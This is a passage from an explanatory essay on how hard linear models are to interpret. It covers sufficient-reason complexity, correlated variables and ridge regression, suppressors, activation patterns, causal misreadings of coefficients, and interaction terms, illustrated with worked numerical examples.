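This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. In their proof, Bassan and colleagues take the whole numbers as coefficients, add one more coefficient of ½, and set the threshold ¼ above the target. The extra variable can change a decision exactly when some of the whole numbers add up to the target. A fast method for finding the minimal set would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

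Checking whether a set of variables is sufficient to determine the model's decisions is coNP-complete. Two applicants who match on those variables but get different decisions prove that the set isn't sufficient. Confirming that no such pair exists is harder, and a method that does this quickly for every model exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Finding a smallest sufficient set | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
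|---|---|---|---|
| For one decision | Fast | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, under standard assumptions |
| For every possible case | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete |

This could matter to a lender whose model gives a tiny coefficient to an applicant's sex. Although the lender can easily see that the coefficient is small, proving that it never changes a decision may be very hard, and removing the variable is easier.

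### When the problem becomes easier or harder

The difficulty depends on having coefficients with many digits. If every coefficient is a whole number from 1 to 100, then 1,000 yes-or-no variables can produce at most 100,001 different totals, and a computer can tabulate which of them occur. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that coarser coefficients make some other hard explanation tasks manageable too. But rounding the coefficients changes the model. Rounding the four-variable rule to whole numbers removes d, so the rounded rule can't be used to check whether d matters in the original.

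The task is also easier when variables can take any value in a range. If a, b and c can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their terms can add up to anything from 0 to 12. Some applicants will then fall just short of 7.5, so d can matter here too. The same 2025 paper proves that this check is fast for smooth additive models, which include linear ones, when the inputs are continuous. An appendix to Bassan and colleagues' 2024 paper states that the hardness result for linear classifiers also holds for continuous inputs, but the example supports the later paper.

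If the inputs are continuous and the score can cross the decision threshold, every variable with a non-zero coefficient can change some decision. The minimal set for a dense model therefore contains all of its variables and is unhelpful as an explanation. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) similarly criticize strict global reasons in general for often including nearly every variable.

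Combining linear models makes even single decisions hard to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, in which several models vote on each decision. They found that explanation tasks that are easy for one linear classifier become intractable with only two.

For example, an applicant might need a yes from two classifiers, one requiring a total of at least 7 and the other a total of at most 7. The applicant then succeeds only with a total of exactly 7, and checking whether any applicant can succeed is again a subset-sum problem. With a single classifier, we could give every variable its most favourable value and check the total. The problem comes from combining the models by voting, since averaging their scores would just produce another linear model. Small ensembles of decision trees don't have this problem.

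### Reasons that usually hold

A strict sufficient reason has to allow for every combination of the other variables, however unlikely. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) show in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that a reason can be much shorter if it only has to hold with high probability. Their example has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, one with a coefficient of 1,000 and the rest with coefficients of 1, and a threshold of 1,250. For a case in which every variable equals 1, a strict reason needs 251 variables, the large one and any 250 others. But if the others are set by fair coin flips, about 500 of them will equal 1, so knowing the large variable alone is enough to predict the decision with a probability above 0.999999.

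Every coefficient in this model is nonzero, but the largest accounts for 99.9% of the variation, so a reader who looked only at that coefficient would miss very little.

Finding the shortest reason for a given probability is intractable even for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the probability to differ slightly from the requested one. Their method ranks the variables by how strongly they support the decision, holds the highest-ranked ones fixed, and fills in the rest at random many times to estimate how often the decision stays the same. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of variables, but high precision takes a lot of computation, even with 500 variables. The proof also assumes that each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is rarely true of real data.

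Probable reasons are less convincing when the coefficients are more even. The earlier applicant had 510 ones out of 1,000 equally weighted variables, and the threshold was 500. Fixing 50 of the ones and drawing the other variables at random gives a yes about 95% of the time, so those 50 variables form a short and apparently strong reason for the decision. But fixing 50 of the same applicant's zeros instead gives a no about 94% of the time, which is an almost equally strong reason for the opposite decision. The 50 ones pushed the total up, but they don't explain why it ended up above the threshold.

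Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extend probable reasons to numerical predictions, using short linear formulas with a fixed limit on the number of terms. In one of their examples, a bank offers an applicant a loan at 8% interest. The explanation has two terms, a low debt ratio that subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history that adds 11.

Their method requires the terms to add up exactly to the prediction for the case being explained. This makes the explanation tidy, but if the bank's model uses 500 variables, the two numbers must also include the effects of the other 498. A reader could easily mistake these two numbers for the model's own coefficients.

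Bassan and colleagues (2026) instead relax the global version. In effect, they measure how often two random applicants who match on a chosen set of variables get the same decision. For the four-variable rule with a threshold of 7.5, and ones and zeros equally likely, applicants who match on a alone get the same decision 81% of the time. This rises to 87.5% for matching on a and b, and to 100% for matching on a, b and c.

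On average, adding a variable to the set never lowers this figure. An algorithm can therefore start with all the variables and try dropping them one at a time. Bassan and colleagues prove that this algorithm is fast for any model if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

Adding a variable to the explanation of a single applicant's decision can make the explanation less reliable. If we know only that a is 1, the chance of a yes is 75%, but learning that c is 0 lowers it to 50%. This is partly why probable reasons for single decisions are so hard to compute for most kinds of model.

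Even a fast algorithm can't find a short list of variables that explains a decision if no such list exists. Suppose the variables in the earlier model with 1,000 normally distributed coefficients are independent and normally distributed, and the threshold is the average prediction. Two cases that match on the ten most heavily weighted variables then get the same decision only about 53% of the time. To reach 90%, they would have to match on about the 550 most heavily weighted.

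### Hard for computers, hard for people

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* separates computational interpretability, which depends on how quickly a computer can produce an explanation, from what people understand. The two can differ widely. A computer can find the 500-variable reason for the applicant with 510 ones almost instantly, but nobody would want to read it. Anyone can work out by hand whether d matters in the four-variable rule, even though deciding whether a variable matters is coNP-complete in general.

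Complexity results describe how the worst-case work grows as models get larger. The hardness proof uses coefficients chosen to encode a difficult subset-sum problem. A credit model fitted to ordinary data may be much easier to analyse, so we can't infer from the proof how long it would take to analyse any particular model. Linear classifiers and neural networks also fall into the same complexity class for the global task, but this doesn't mean that people find them equally hard to understand.

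None of these proofs involved tests on people. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people predicted a model's output better from sufficient or contrastive reasons than from additive importance scores. Those results support using such reasons when they are short, but they don't help with a dense model whose reasons contain hundreds of variables.

Most readers want to know how often a variable with a small coefficient changes the decision in real cases. A computer can estimate that by changing the variable in a sample of past cases and counting how many decisions change. It is hard to determine whether the variable could change the decision in even one of 10³⁰⁰ imaginable cases, but most readers don't need to know that. A lender who has to guarantee that a variable never affects anyone does, and can't rely on a sample, however large.

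## What does a coefficient mean when variables are correlated?

When variables are independent and standardised, each squared coefficient measures how much its variable contributes to the variation in the predictions. Real variables are seldom independent. Larger flats tend to have more rooms, people with higher incomes tend to have higher credit limits, and neighbouring parts of the brain tend to be active at the same time. When the other variables in a model closely predict one of them, statisticians call this multicollinearity. It makes a single coefficient much harder to interpret, even though the model's arithmetic is no harder.

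### Holding the other variables fixed

In the rent formula, the coefficient of 12 for floor area is the difference in predicted rent between two flats that differ by one square metre but have the same age and the same distance to the station. There are plenty of such pairs. If we add the number of rooms to the model, the two flats must also have the same number of rooms, so the extra square metre has to make an existing room or hallway bigger. If we also add the area of every room and hallway, no such pair can exist, because the total can't grow while all its parts stay the same.

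When variables are correlated, pairs of cases that differ much in one variable but match on the others are usually possible but rare. If two normally distributed variables are uncorrelated, two cases with the same value of the second variable differ by at least one standard deviation in the first about 48% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, this falls to about 2%. Each additional correlated variable that has to match makes such pairs rarer.

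In a least-squares fit, a variable's coefficient is the slope of the outcome against the part of that variable that the other variables can't predict. With two variables correlated at 0.95, that part has only about a tenth of the variable's variance, and least squares has to estimate the coefficient from it.

### Two variables that nearly coincide

Suppose floor area and number of rooms correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.60 and 0.50 with rent. All three are standardised. The part of floor area that the number of rooms can't predict is area − 0.95 × rooms, which has a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Its covariance with rent, a measure of how far the two vary together, is 0.60 − 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.125. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the coefficient, and the same steps work for rooms:

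area: (0.60 − 0.95 × 0.50) / 0.0975 = 1.28

rooms: (0.50 − 0.95 × 0.60) / 0.0975 = −0.72

Flats with more rooms cost more in these data, yet the coefficient for rooms is negative. It measures how price changes with the number of rooms among flats of the same size, and among those, the ones with more rooms are cheaper.

Suppose that in another set of flats the correlation between rooms and rent is 0.58 instead of 0.50, and everything else is the same. The first coefficient falls by more than half, to 0.50, and the second changes sign, to 0.10. Both numerators are small differences between larger numbers, and dividing by 0.0975 magnifies any change in them about tenfold.

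### The variance inflation factor

To measure how much correlation magnifies the uncertainty of a coefficient, statisticians fit a second linear model that predicts the variable from all the others. R² is the share of its variation that this second model explains. It has nothing to do with how well the original model predicts the outcome. The variance inflation factor is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

and for a standardised variable it enters the coefficient's variance like this:

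variance of the coefficient = (unexplained variance of the outcome / number of cases) × VIF

| Share of the variable that the others predict (R²) | VIF | Coefficient's standard error is multiplied by | Standard deviation left when the others are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

By a common rule of thumb, a factor above 10 is severe. In the flats example, the factor is 10.3 for both variables. With 30 flats, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.45, so the true coefficient for rooms could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 0.2.

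The formula separates two causes of uncertainty, too few cases and too much correlation. More cases can compensate for correlation, but a variable with a factor of 10,000 needs 10,000 times as many cases for its coefficient to be as precise as it would be if the variable were uncorrelated with the rest. Textbooks usually derive the formula by assuming that a true linear model generated the data. Sharma and colleagues show that without that assumption, the formula gives a lower bound on how much the coefficients vary from one dataset to the next.

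### Why the predictions hardly change

It may seem odd that a model can predict well with coefficients this unsteady. The reason becomes clearer if we rewrite the two models of rent in terms of the sum and the difference of the variables:

1.28 × area − 0.72 × rooms = 0.28 × (area + rooms) + 1.00 × (area − rooms)

0.50 × area + 0.10 × rooms = 0.30 × (area + rooms) + 0.20 × (area − rooms)

The coefficient for the sum of size and rooms is almost the same in both models. Nearly all of the change is in the coefficient for the difference between them, and that difference is close to zero for most flats. For a flat one standard deviation above average in both size and rooms, the first model predicts 0.56 and the second predicts 0.61. Across all flats, the two sets of predictions correlate at 0.92.

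For a flat that is one standard deviation above average in size and one below average in number of rooms, the first model predicts 2.00 and the second predicts 0.40. If the variables are normally distributed, fewer than one flat in a billion is that lopsided, so a test on similar data almost certainly wouldn't reveal the difference. Someone would soon notice it if they used the models on converted warehouses, which are large and often have a single room.

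With more variables, the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of variables, replaces the single correlation of 0.95. Its eigenvectors define combinations of the variables that are uncorrelated with one another, and its eigenvalues are the variances of those combinations. For the flats, the combinations are the sum and the difference, and their eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05 when each is scaled to unit length. Least squares divides each combination's covariance with the outcome by its eigenvalue. This roughly halves chance variation in the covariance for the sum and multiplies it by twenty for the difference.

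The eigenvalues also measure how much accuracy the model loses when the coefficients change. If we move the coefficients one unit away from the least-squares solution along an eigenvector, the average squared error rises by the eigenvalue times the outcome's variance. Sharma and colleagues call the directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", by analogy with physical systems that can move a long way with little energy. The smallest eigenvalue in their superconductor data is about 0.00005, so moving the coefficients a full unit in that direction raises the error by only about 0.005% of the outcome's variance.

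### Superconductors with 81 variables

Sharma and colleagues used those data, on 21,263 compounds, to test whether a physicist could learn from a linear model which properties of the elements matter for superconductivity. They required the coefficients to be much the same in every sample from the same source, and variables with nearly the same physical meaning to have coefficients of the same sign and similar size.

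They first fitted the model to 810 compounds, ten for each of the 81 variables, and repeated this 500 times with resampled data. For many variables, the coefficient varied between samples by at least its average size. The model failed the first condition even though its predictions were good.

With 200 compounds per variable, the coefficients became much steadier. The model explained 73.5% of the variation in new data, almost the same as in the training data, so it wasn't overfitting. But it still failed the second condition. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, yet their coefficients had opposite signs. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest coefficients and an inflation factor of about 10,000, which means the other 80 variables could predict it almost perfectly.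 Raising it by one standard deviation while holding them fixed would change it by about 100 times as much as it typically varies when they are fixed.

The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated glass. They used six physical quantities to predict how far particles move, and averaged each one over ten different distances. Averages over neighbouring distances were nearly identical, but their coefficients switched between positive and negative.

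Sharma and colleagues regard such signs as physically inconsistent, which may be too harsh. Atomic masses of 16 and 64 have a mean of 40 and a geometric mean of 32, while masses of 36 and 44 have a mean of 40 and a geometric mean of 39.8. The gap between the two means therefore measures how unequal the masses are, and a model that gives the means opposite signs may be using that gap. But the dataset also contains the standard deviation and range of the masses, which measure inequality too. To understand how the model uses atomic mass, a physicist would have to interpret all ten of its coefficients together, along with the correlations between the variables. The full set of 81 variables has 3,240 pairwise correlations.

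### Ridge regression steadies the coefficients

Ridge regression minimises

average squared error + α × sum of squared coefficients

where the analyst chooses α. The solution is the same as for least squares except that α is added to every eigenvalue before the division. Large eigenvalues hardly notice, but small ones no longer magnify noise so much. For the flats, an α of 0.1 reduces the multiplier for the difference from 20 to 6.7 and leaves the multiplier for the sum at about 0.5. When the correlation between rooms and rent changes from 0.50 to 0.58, the coefficient for area now falls from 0.60 to 0.35, instead of from 1.28 to 0.50.

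Sharma and colleagues prove a simple guarantee for a version of the variance inflation factor adapted to ridge. A combination of variables with eigenvalue λ contributes 1/λ to the ordinary factor, and λ / (λ + α)² to the ridge version. This second expression is largest when λ equals α, where it comes to 1/(4α). A variable's factor is a weighted average of these contributions, so

VIF ≤ 1 / (4α)

for any number of variables, however strongly they correlate. An α of 0.025 is enough to keep every factor at or below 10. In the two physics datasets and five others, on subjects that included wine, household energy and online news, the largest factor stayed close to this limit over a wide range of α.

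So ridge solves the problem of unsteady coefficients, but the analyst still has to choose α, and the choice can decide how the coefficients look. These are the results for the flats with the original correlations:

| α | Coefficient for area | Coefficient for rooms | Variation in rent explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | −0.72 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 34% |

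Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the coefficient for rooms changes sign, with little effect on accuracy. Sharma and colleagues warn that the whole pattern of coefficients can change while the predictions stay about as good. Analysts normally choose the α that predicts best on held-out data, but that is no reason to think its coefficients are the right ones to interpret.

As the ridge penalty α grows, the coefficients become proportional to each variable's plain correlation with the outcome. With a moderate penalty, each coefficient is a compromise between how the variable relates to the outcome when the other variables are held fixed and how it relates when they are ignored. Both descriptions are valid, but a mixture of them is hard to put into words.

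Ridge also divides credit among variables that duplicate each other. When α is 0.1, a variable that correlates at 0.60 with the outcome, and with nothing else in the model, gets a coefficient of 0.55. With ten identical copies of that variable in the dataset, each gets 0.06. A variable that is unrelated to the copies and correlates at only 0.20 with the outcome gets 0.18, so a reader who ranks variables by coefficient would put the weaker predictor first.

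Analysts can also change the set of variables. They can drop near-duplicates, though chance may determine which ones remain. They can also replace the variables with a few uncorrelated combinations, but then they have to interpret each combination.

### Variables that only cancel noise

Even a perfectly steady coefficient can mislead. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two measurements:

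x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its two coefficients are the same size, even though x₂ is unrelated to the signal and can't predict it alone. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor.

Standardising doesn't help. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, the standardised coefficients are 3.16 and −3.00, and more data would only make the estimates more precise. Without the suppressor, the best linear model explains 10% of the variation in the signal instead of all of it.

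Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a medical case, a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model has to correct for age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, so that the model's score is

blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

The negative coefficient on age means that an older person is less likely to have the disease than a younger one with the same blood pressure. This is because a reading of 140 is 25 above normal for a 30-year-old but only 5 above normal for a 70-year-old. A doctor who sees the coefficient may wrongly conclude that older people in general are less likely to have the disease.

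Correlated variables complicate audits for discrimination. If a hiring model has a large coefficient for sex, it may be using sex to predict how well someone will work. Or it may be using sex to correct another measurement, such as a test on which men and women score differently for reasons unrelated to the job. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that we can't distinguish these cases from the coefficient alone, only by knowing how the data arose.

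The same coefficients can therefore mean different things in different data. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, coefficients of 1 and −1 would mean that each variable carries its own information about the outcome. To know which variables in a 1,000-variable model are suppressors, a reader would need the 499,500 pairwise correlations as well as the coefficients, and even then might not know whether a variable is a cause.

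An irrelevant variable becomes a suppressor only if it shares noise with a variable that carries information. If they share little noise, its coefficient in the best model is small. Much of the work on suppressors comes from research on brain recordings, where shared noise is hard to avoid because many sensors pick up the same disturbances.

### Haufe's activation pattern

Neuroscientists often train a linear model to work out from brain signals what a person is seeing or doing, then draw the coefficients as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed drawing a different map, the activation pattern:

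pattern = covariance matrix × coefficients

The covariance matrix lists the variance of each variable and its covariance with every other variable. Multiplying it by the coefficients gives the covariance between each variable and the model's output. So the pattern describes how each variable tends to differ between cases with high and low predictions, whatever its role in the calculation.

In the example with noise three times as large as the signal, x₁ has a variance of 10, x₂ has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 9. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the pattern is

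x₁: 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 0

The suppressor's entry in the pattern is zero. The pattern also removes the confusing signs in the two models of rent. The first model has coefficients of 1.28 and −0.72, but its pattern is 0.60 and 0.50. The second model's pattern is 0.60 and 0.58. Both entries are positive in each model, as one would expect for size and rooms, and they hardly differ between the models.

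These numbers are the correlations with rent that the example started from. On its training data, a least-squares model's errors are uncorrelated with every variable in it, so a variable's covariance with the predictions equals its covariance with the real outcome. An analyst could therefore compute the pattern from that data without fitting the model. The two covariances differ for models trained with a ridge penalty or by another procedure. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern to non-linear models by approximating the model around each case with a linear one. It computes the pattern from the approximation's output, because using the real outcome would explain the task and not the model.

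In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023), Mauri, Cerri and colleagues doubt that the pattern explains the model either. The pattern depends on the coefficients only through the predictions, so two models that predict almost equally well will have almost the same pattern, even if they use entirely different variables.

They demonstrated this with brain scans of 2,600 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained two linear models to predict a person's age and forced most of the coefficients to be zero. One model could use only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Each model's average error was within 6% of that of a model that could use the whole brain. The two models' patterns looked very similar, and each highlighted regions that its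 model had never used.

This is a decisive objection to using the pattern to find out what a model relies on. If the scanner produced faulty values in one hemisphere, we could tell whether the predictions were at risk from the coefficients but not from the pattern. The objection is much weaker if the aim is to learn how brains change with age, because then it is an advantage that two accurate models give the same answer. Mauri and colleagues propose a model that has two maps from the start, one of the average effect of age on each part of the brain and another, calculated from the first, for making predictions.

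Researchers still use the pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw coefficients gave weight to sources that only cancelled correlated noise. The paper interprets only the size of the resulting values, since their signs can still depend on arbitrary factors, such as correlations between sources.

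### Reading coefficients as causes

People often want to know from a model what would happen if they changed something. Lipton's example of flu vaccination shows why a coefficient may not tell them. Take 1,000 healthy adults, of whom 20% are vaccinated, and 1,000 frail people, of whom 80% are. Suppose the vaccine lowers everyone's risk of flu by 3 percentage points:

| Risk of flu | Not vaccinated | Vaccinated |
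|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | 2% |
| Frail | 13% | 10% |

Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 84 catch flu, compared with 66 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only variable therefore gives it a coefficient of +1.8 points. Adding frailty to the model changes this to −3:

risk in % = 5 − 3 × vaccinated + 8 × frail

Both models correctly describe the same 2,000 people. The first compares vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, who are mostly healthier. The second compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people of equal health, and if nothing else affects both vaccination and flu, its coefficient for vaccination is the effect of the vaccine.

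The frailty coefficient, 8 points, is how much frailty would raise the risk if it didn't also lead people to get vaccinated. Frail people are vaccinated more often, so their risk as a group is only 6.2 points higher than healthy people's (10.6% against 4.4%). The model therefore gives the whole effect of vaccination but only part of the effect of frailty.

In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this error after the table where medical papers usually list a model's coefficients side by side. In their example, researchers want to know whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, and they include smoking and age because both may affect infection as well as stroke. If the model is right, the coefficient for HIV is its total effect on stroke risk. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect smoking has by making infection more likely, and the coefficient for age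 leaves out any effect age has through smoking or infection.

An unmeasured variable can increase the difference. Suppose stress affects smoking and stroke but not HIV infection or age, and nobody recorded it. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because the model holds smoking fixed. The coefficient for smoking is wrong, because it includes some of the effect of stress. The coefficient for age is wrong too. If both age and stress lead people to smoke more, then among people who smoke equally, the older ones tend to be less stressed. Holding smoking fixed therefore creates a correlation between age and stress, so the coefficient for age also includes some of the effect of stress.

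Westreich and Greenland (2013) recommend labelling each coefficient as a total or a direct effect, and fitting a separate model for each variable whose total effect matters. This is manageable with three variables, but with 500 it could require 500 models, each with its own assumptions about what causes what. Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (2018) that researchers still commonly reported several kinds of effect from one model in a single table.

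### What remains exact

None of these problems affects what a coefficient means inside the model. If one input increases by one unit and the others stay fixed, the prediction changes by exactly the coefficient. That holds even for unrealistic inputs, and whether the variable is a cause, a suppressor or a near-copy of another. This is Räz's distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand the world.

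Some people need only the first. A programmer can calculate how much a faulty sensor will change a prediction by multiplying the sensor's error by its coefficient. A loan applicant who wants a higher score can also rely on the coefficients, provided the lender's model stays the same. Lipton mentions that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the variables in FICO's credit scores, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. They can use the model's coefficient for the debt ratio to calculate exactly how much this adds to the sum behind their score, even though the higher limit doesn't make them any more able to repay a loan.

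## What do interactions do to readability?

A loan applicant can use a coefficient to calculate the effect of a change because that effect is the same for everyone. With an interaction, it no longer is. To add an interaction to a linear model, analysts usually multiply two variables and treat the product as a further variable:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

Statisticians still call this a linear model, because it is linear in its coefficients. For least squares, the product is just one more column of numbers. But the prediction is no longer linear in the variables. Raising x₁ by one unit changes it by

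b₁ + b₃x₂

so no single number answers the question "what does x₁ do?"

### An effect that changes sign

Suppose rents follow a slightly different formula from before:

rent = 120 + 12 × floor area + 10 × distance + 4 × age − 3 × age × distance

With the interaction, one more year of age changes the rent by 4 − 3 × distance euros, so age raises the rent near the station and lowers it further out. Perhaps the old buildings near the station are more attractive than those further out.

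| Distance to the station | Effect of one more year of age |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | +2.50 euros |
| 1 km | +1 euro |
| 2 km | −2 euros |
| 3 km | −5 euros |

The coefficient of 4 for age is correct only for a flat right at the station. The coefficient of 10 for distance is even more misleading, because it seems to mean that rents rise with distance, when they do so only for buildings less than about three years old.

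*Casualty Sensitivity in Wartime*, a paper on public support for wars, says analysts shouldn't read the separate coefficients as general effects unless zero is a value they care about. It also says they should keep both separate variables in any model that includes their product. Dropping the distance term because its coefficient of 10 looks small would mean assuming that distance makes no difference to the rent of a brand-new flat. The paper also advises calculating the effect at meaningful values, as the table does.

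Even the table depends on the assumption that the effect changes along a straight line. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) points out that a product term forces this. In the rent formula, the effect of a year falls by 3 euros with each kilometre, whether it is the first or the tenth.

An interaction also makes a single prediction harder to explain. The 40-year-old flat of 50 square metres, 1.5 kilometres from the station, now has a predicted rent of 715 euros, 85 euros below the average flat's. The separate effects of size, distance and age still lower the rent by 100 euros. The combination of age and nearness to the station adds back 15 euros, and any split of those 15 euros between age and distance is a convention.

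### Thousands of possible terms

A model with p variables has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the number of triples grows even faster.

| Variables | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 81, as in the superconductor data | 3,240 | 85,320 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

If a model with 100 variables includes an interaction between every pair, the effect of each variable depends on the values of the other 99. One prediction requires 10,000 multiplications, which would take a person nearly 28 hours at ten seconds each.

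Few models include an interaction for every pair of variables. The New Zealand heart-risk model with 12 variables includes interactions for three of the 66 possible pairs, few enough for a reader to study one by one.

The calculation for an individual case can also be simpler than the whole model. Suppose each of the 100 variables records whether a patient has a particular condition, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a patient with five conditions, only five separate terms and ten products can differ from zero, and a doctor could read all fifteen. But if the analyst had used −1 for no, all 4,950 products would differ from zero for every patient, even though the model could make the same predictions.

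### The same model with different coefficients

The choice of coding also affects what the coefficients seem to mean. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but cause a rash in anyone who takes both. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for people who take each drug and 0 for people who don't, the rash is simply x₁x₂. With the other coding, z is 1 for people who take the drug and −1 for the rest, so x = (1 + z)/2 and

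x₁x₂ = (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)/4 = ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂

The two versions make the same prediction for every patient, but only the second gives each drug an effect of its own. This is because their separate coefficients describe different comparisons. In the first version, a drug's coefficient describes its effect on people who don't take the other drug, while in the second it describes the drug's average effect if half of people take the other one. On that average, the first drug raises the chance of a rash from zero to one half, which is twice its coefficient because z₁ rises by two units.

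Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, compare this rule with two others:

| The outcome is 1 when | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both are present | x₁x₂ | ¼ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ + ¼z₁z₂ |
| at least one is present | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | ¾ + ¼z₁ + ¼z₂ − ¼z₁z₂ |
| exactly one is present | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | ½ − ½z₁z₂ |

In the middle column, "both" looks like a pure interaction, and "at least one" looks like two separate effects with a correction. In the last column, the two have the same separate effects, and their interactions differ only in sign. "Exactly one" has two separate effects in the middle column and none in the last.

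Numerical variables raise the same problem, because the analyst can choose where zero lies. For example,

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side has two separate effects and an interaction, and the right side has only an interaction. If the variables are independent and standardised, the interaction accounts for a third of the variation on the left and all of it on the right.

### What centring does

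A common remedy is to centre the variables, which means subtracting each one's average before multiplying. The new rent formula then becomes

rent = 800 + 12 × (area − 60) − 80 × (distance − 2) − 2 × (age − 30) − 3 × (age − 30) × (distance − 2)

The predictions and the coefficient of the product are the same as before. But the coefficient of distance is now −80 and that of age is −2, as in the original formula without an interaction. Each is the effect for a flat that is average in the other variable, which is usually more useful than the effect when the other variable is zero.

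Standardising centres the variables in an interaction only if the analyst does it before multiplying them. If the analyst standardises first, age gets a standardised coefficient of −50 and distance one of −40. If the analyst multiplies first and then standardises all the columns, age gets +100 and distance +5. Anyone who ranks variables by their standardised coefficients needs to know which order the analyst used.

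Centring also makes the coefficients depend on which cases are in the data. In a more compact city, where the average distance is 1 kilometre, centring the same formula would give age a coefficient of +1 instead of −2, so two analysts could use the same model and report opposite effects of age.

When variables are correlated, centring may not determine their separate coefficients uniquely, even for one dataset. Lengerich and colleagues consider subtracting other constants, α from x₁ and β from x₂, before multiplying. If x₁ and x₂ are standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, the resulting product averages zero whenever α × β = −0.5. Two such choices are α = 0.5 with β = −1, and α = −0.5 with β = 1. In the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the first choice gives x₁ a separate coefficient of 0 and the second gives it 2. To choose one division between separate effects and interaction, they propose the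 functional ANOVA, which leaves to the interaction only what separate effects can't explain.

Correlation also makes it hard to tell an interaction from a curved effect of one variable. If floor area and number of rooms are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the product of the two centred variables has a correlation of 0.97 with the square of centred floor area. A large coefficient for the product may then mean only that rent doesn't rise with floor area in a straight line.

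### How many interacting variables can people follow?

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how well people understand interactions in data. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience with such data. They completed sentences describing bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing.

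More variables normally mean more bars to look at, so the researchers tried to keep the amount of information constant. They compared a three-way interaction, which takes eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions, which together take eight. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. "I kept losing information," one participant said, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study.

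The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four variables together. An experiment with 30 people can show that performance falls steeply, and does so more convincingly when the participants are used to such graphs, but it can't fix the limit exactly. The number also depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, had earlier proposed a limit of four dimensions including the outcome, which put the limit at three-way interactions. They also asked experienced academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way.

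Interactions may be hard to read partly because of bar graphs. In *Learning to detect patterns in 2 × 2 graphs*, Matthews, Broderick and Kozlowski (2026) trained 416 adults to sort unlabelled graphs by trial and error. Those who had to detect two-way interactions did much better with line graphs than with bar graphs of the same numbers. In a line graph, readers can see an interaction at a glance because the two lines aren't parallel.

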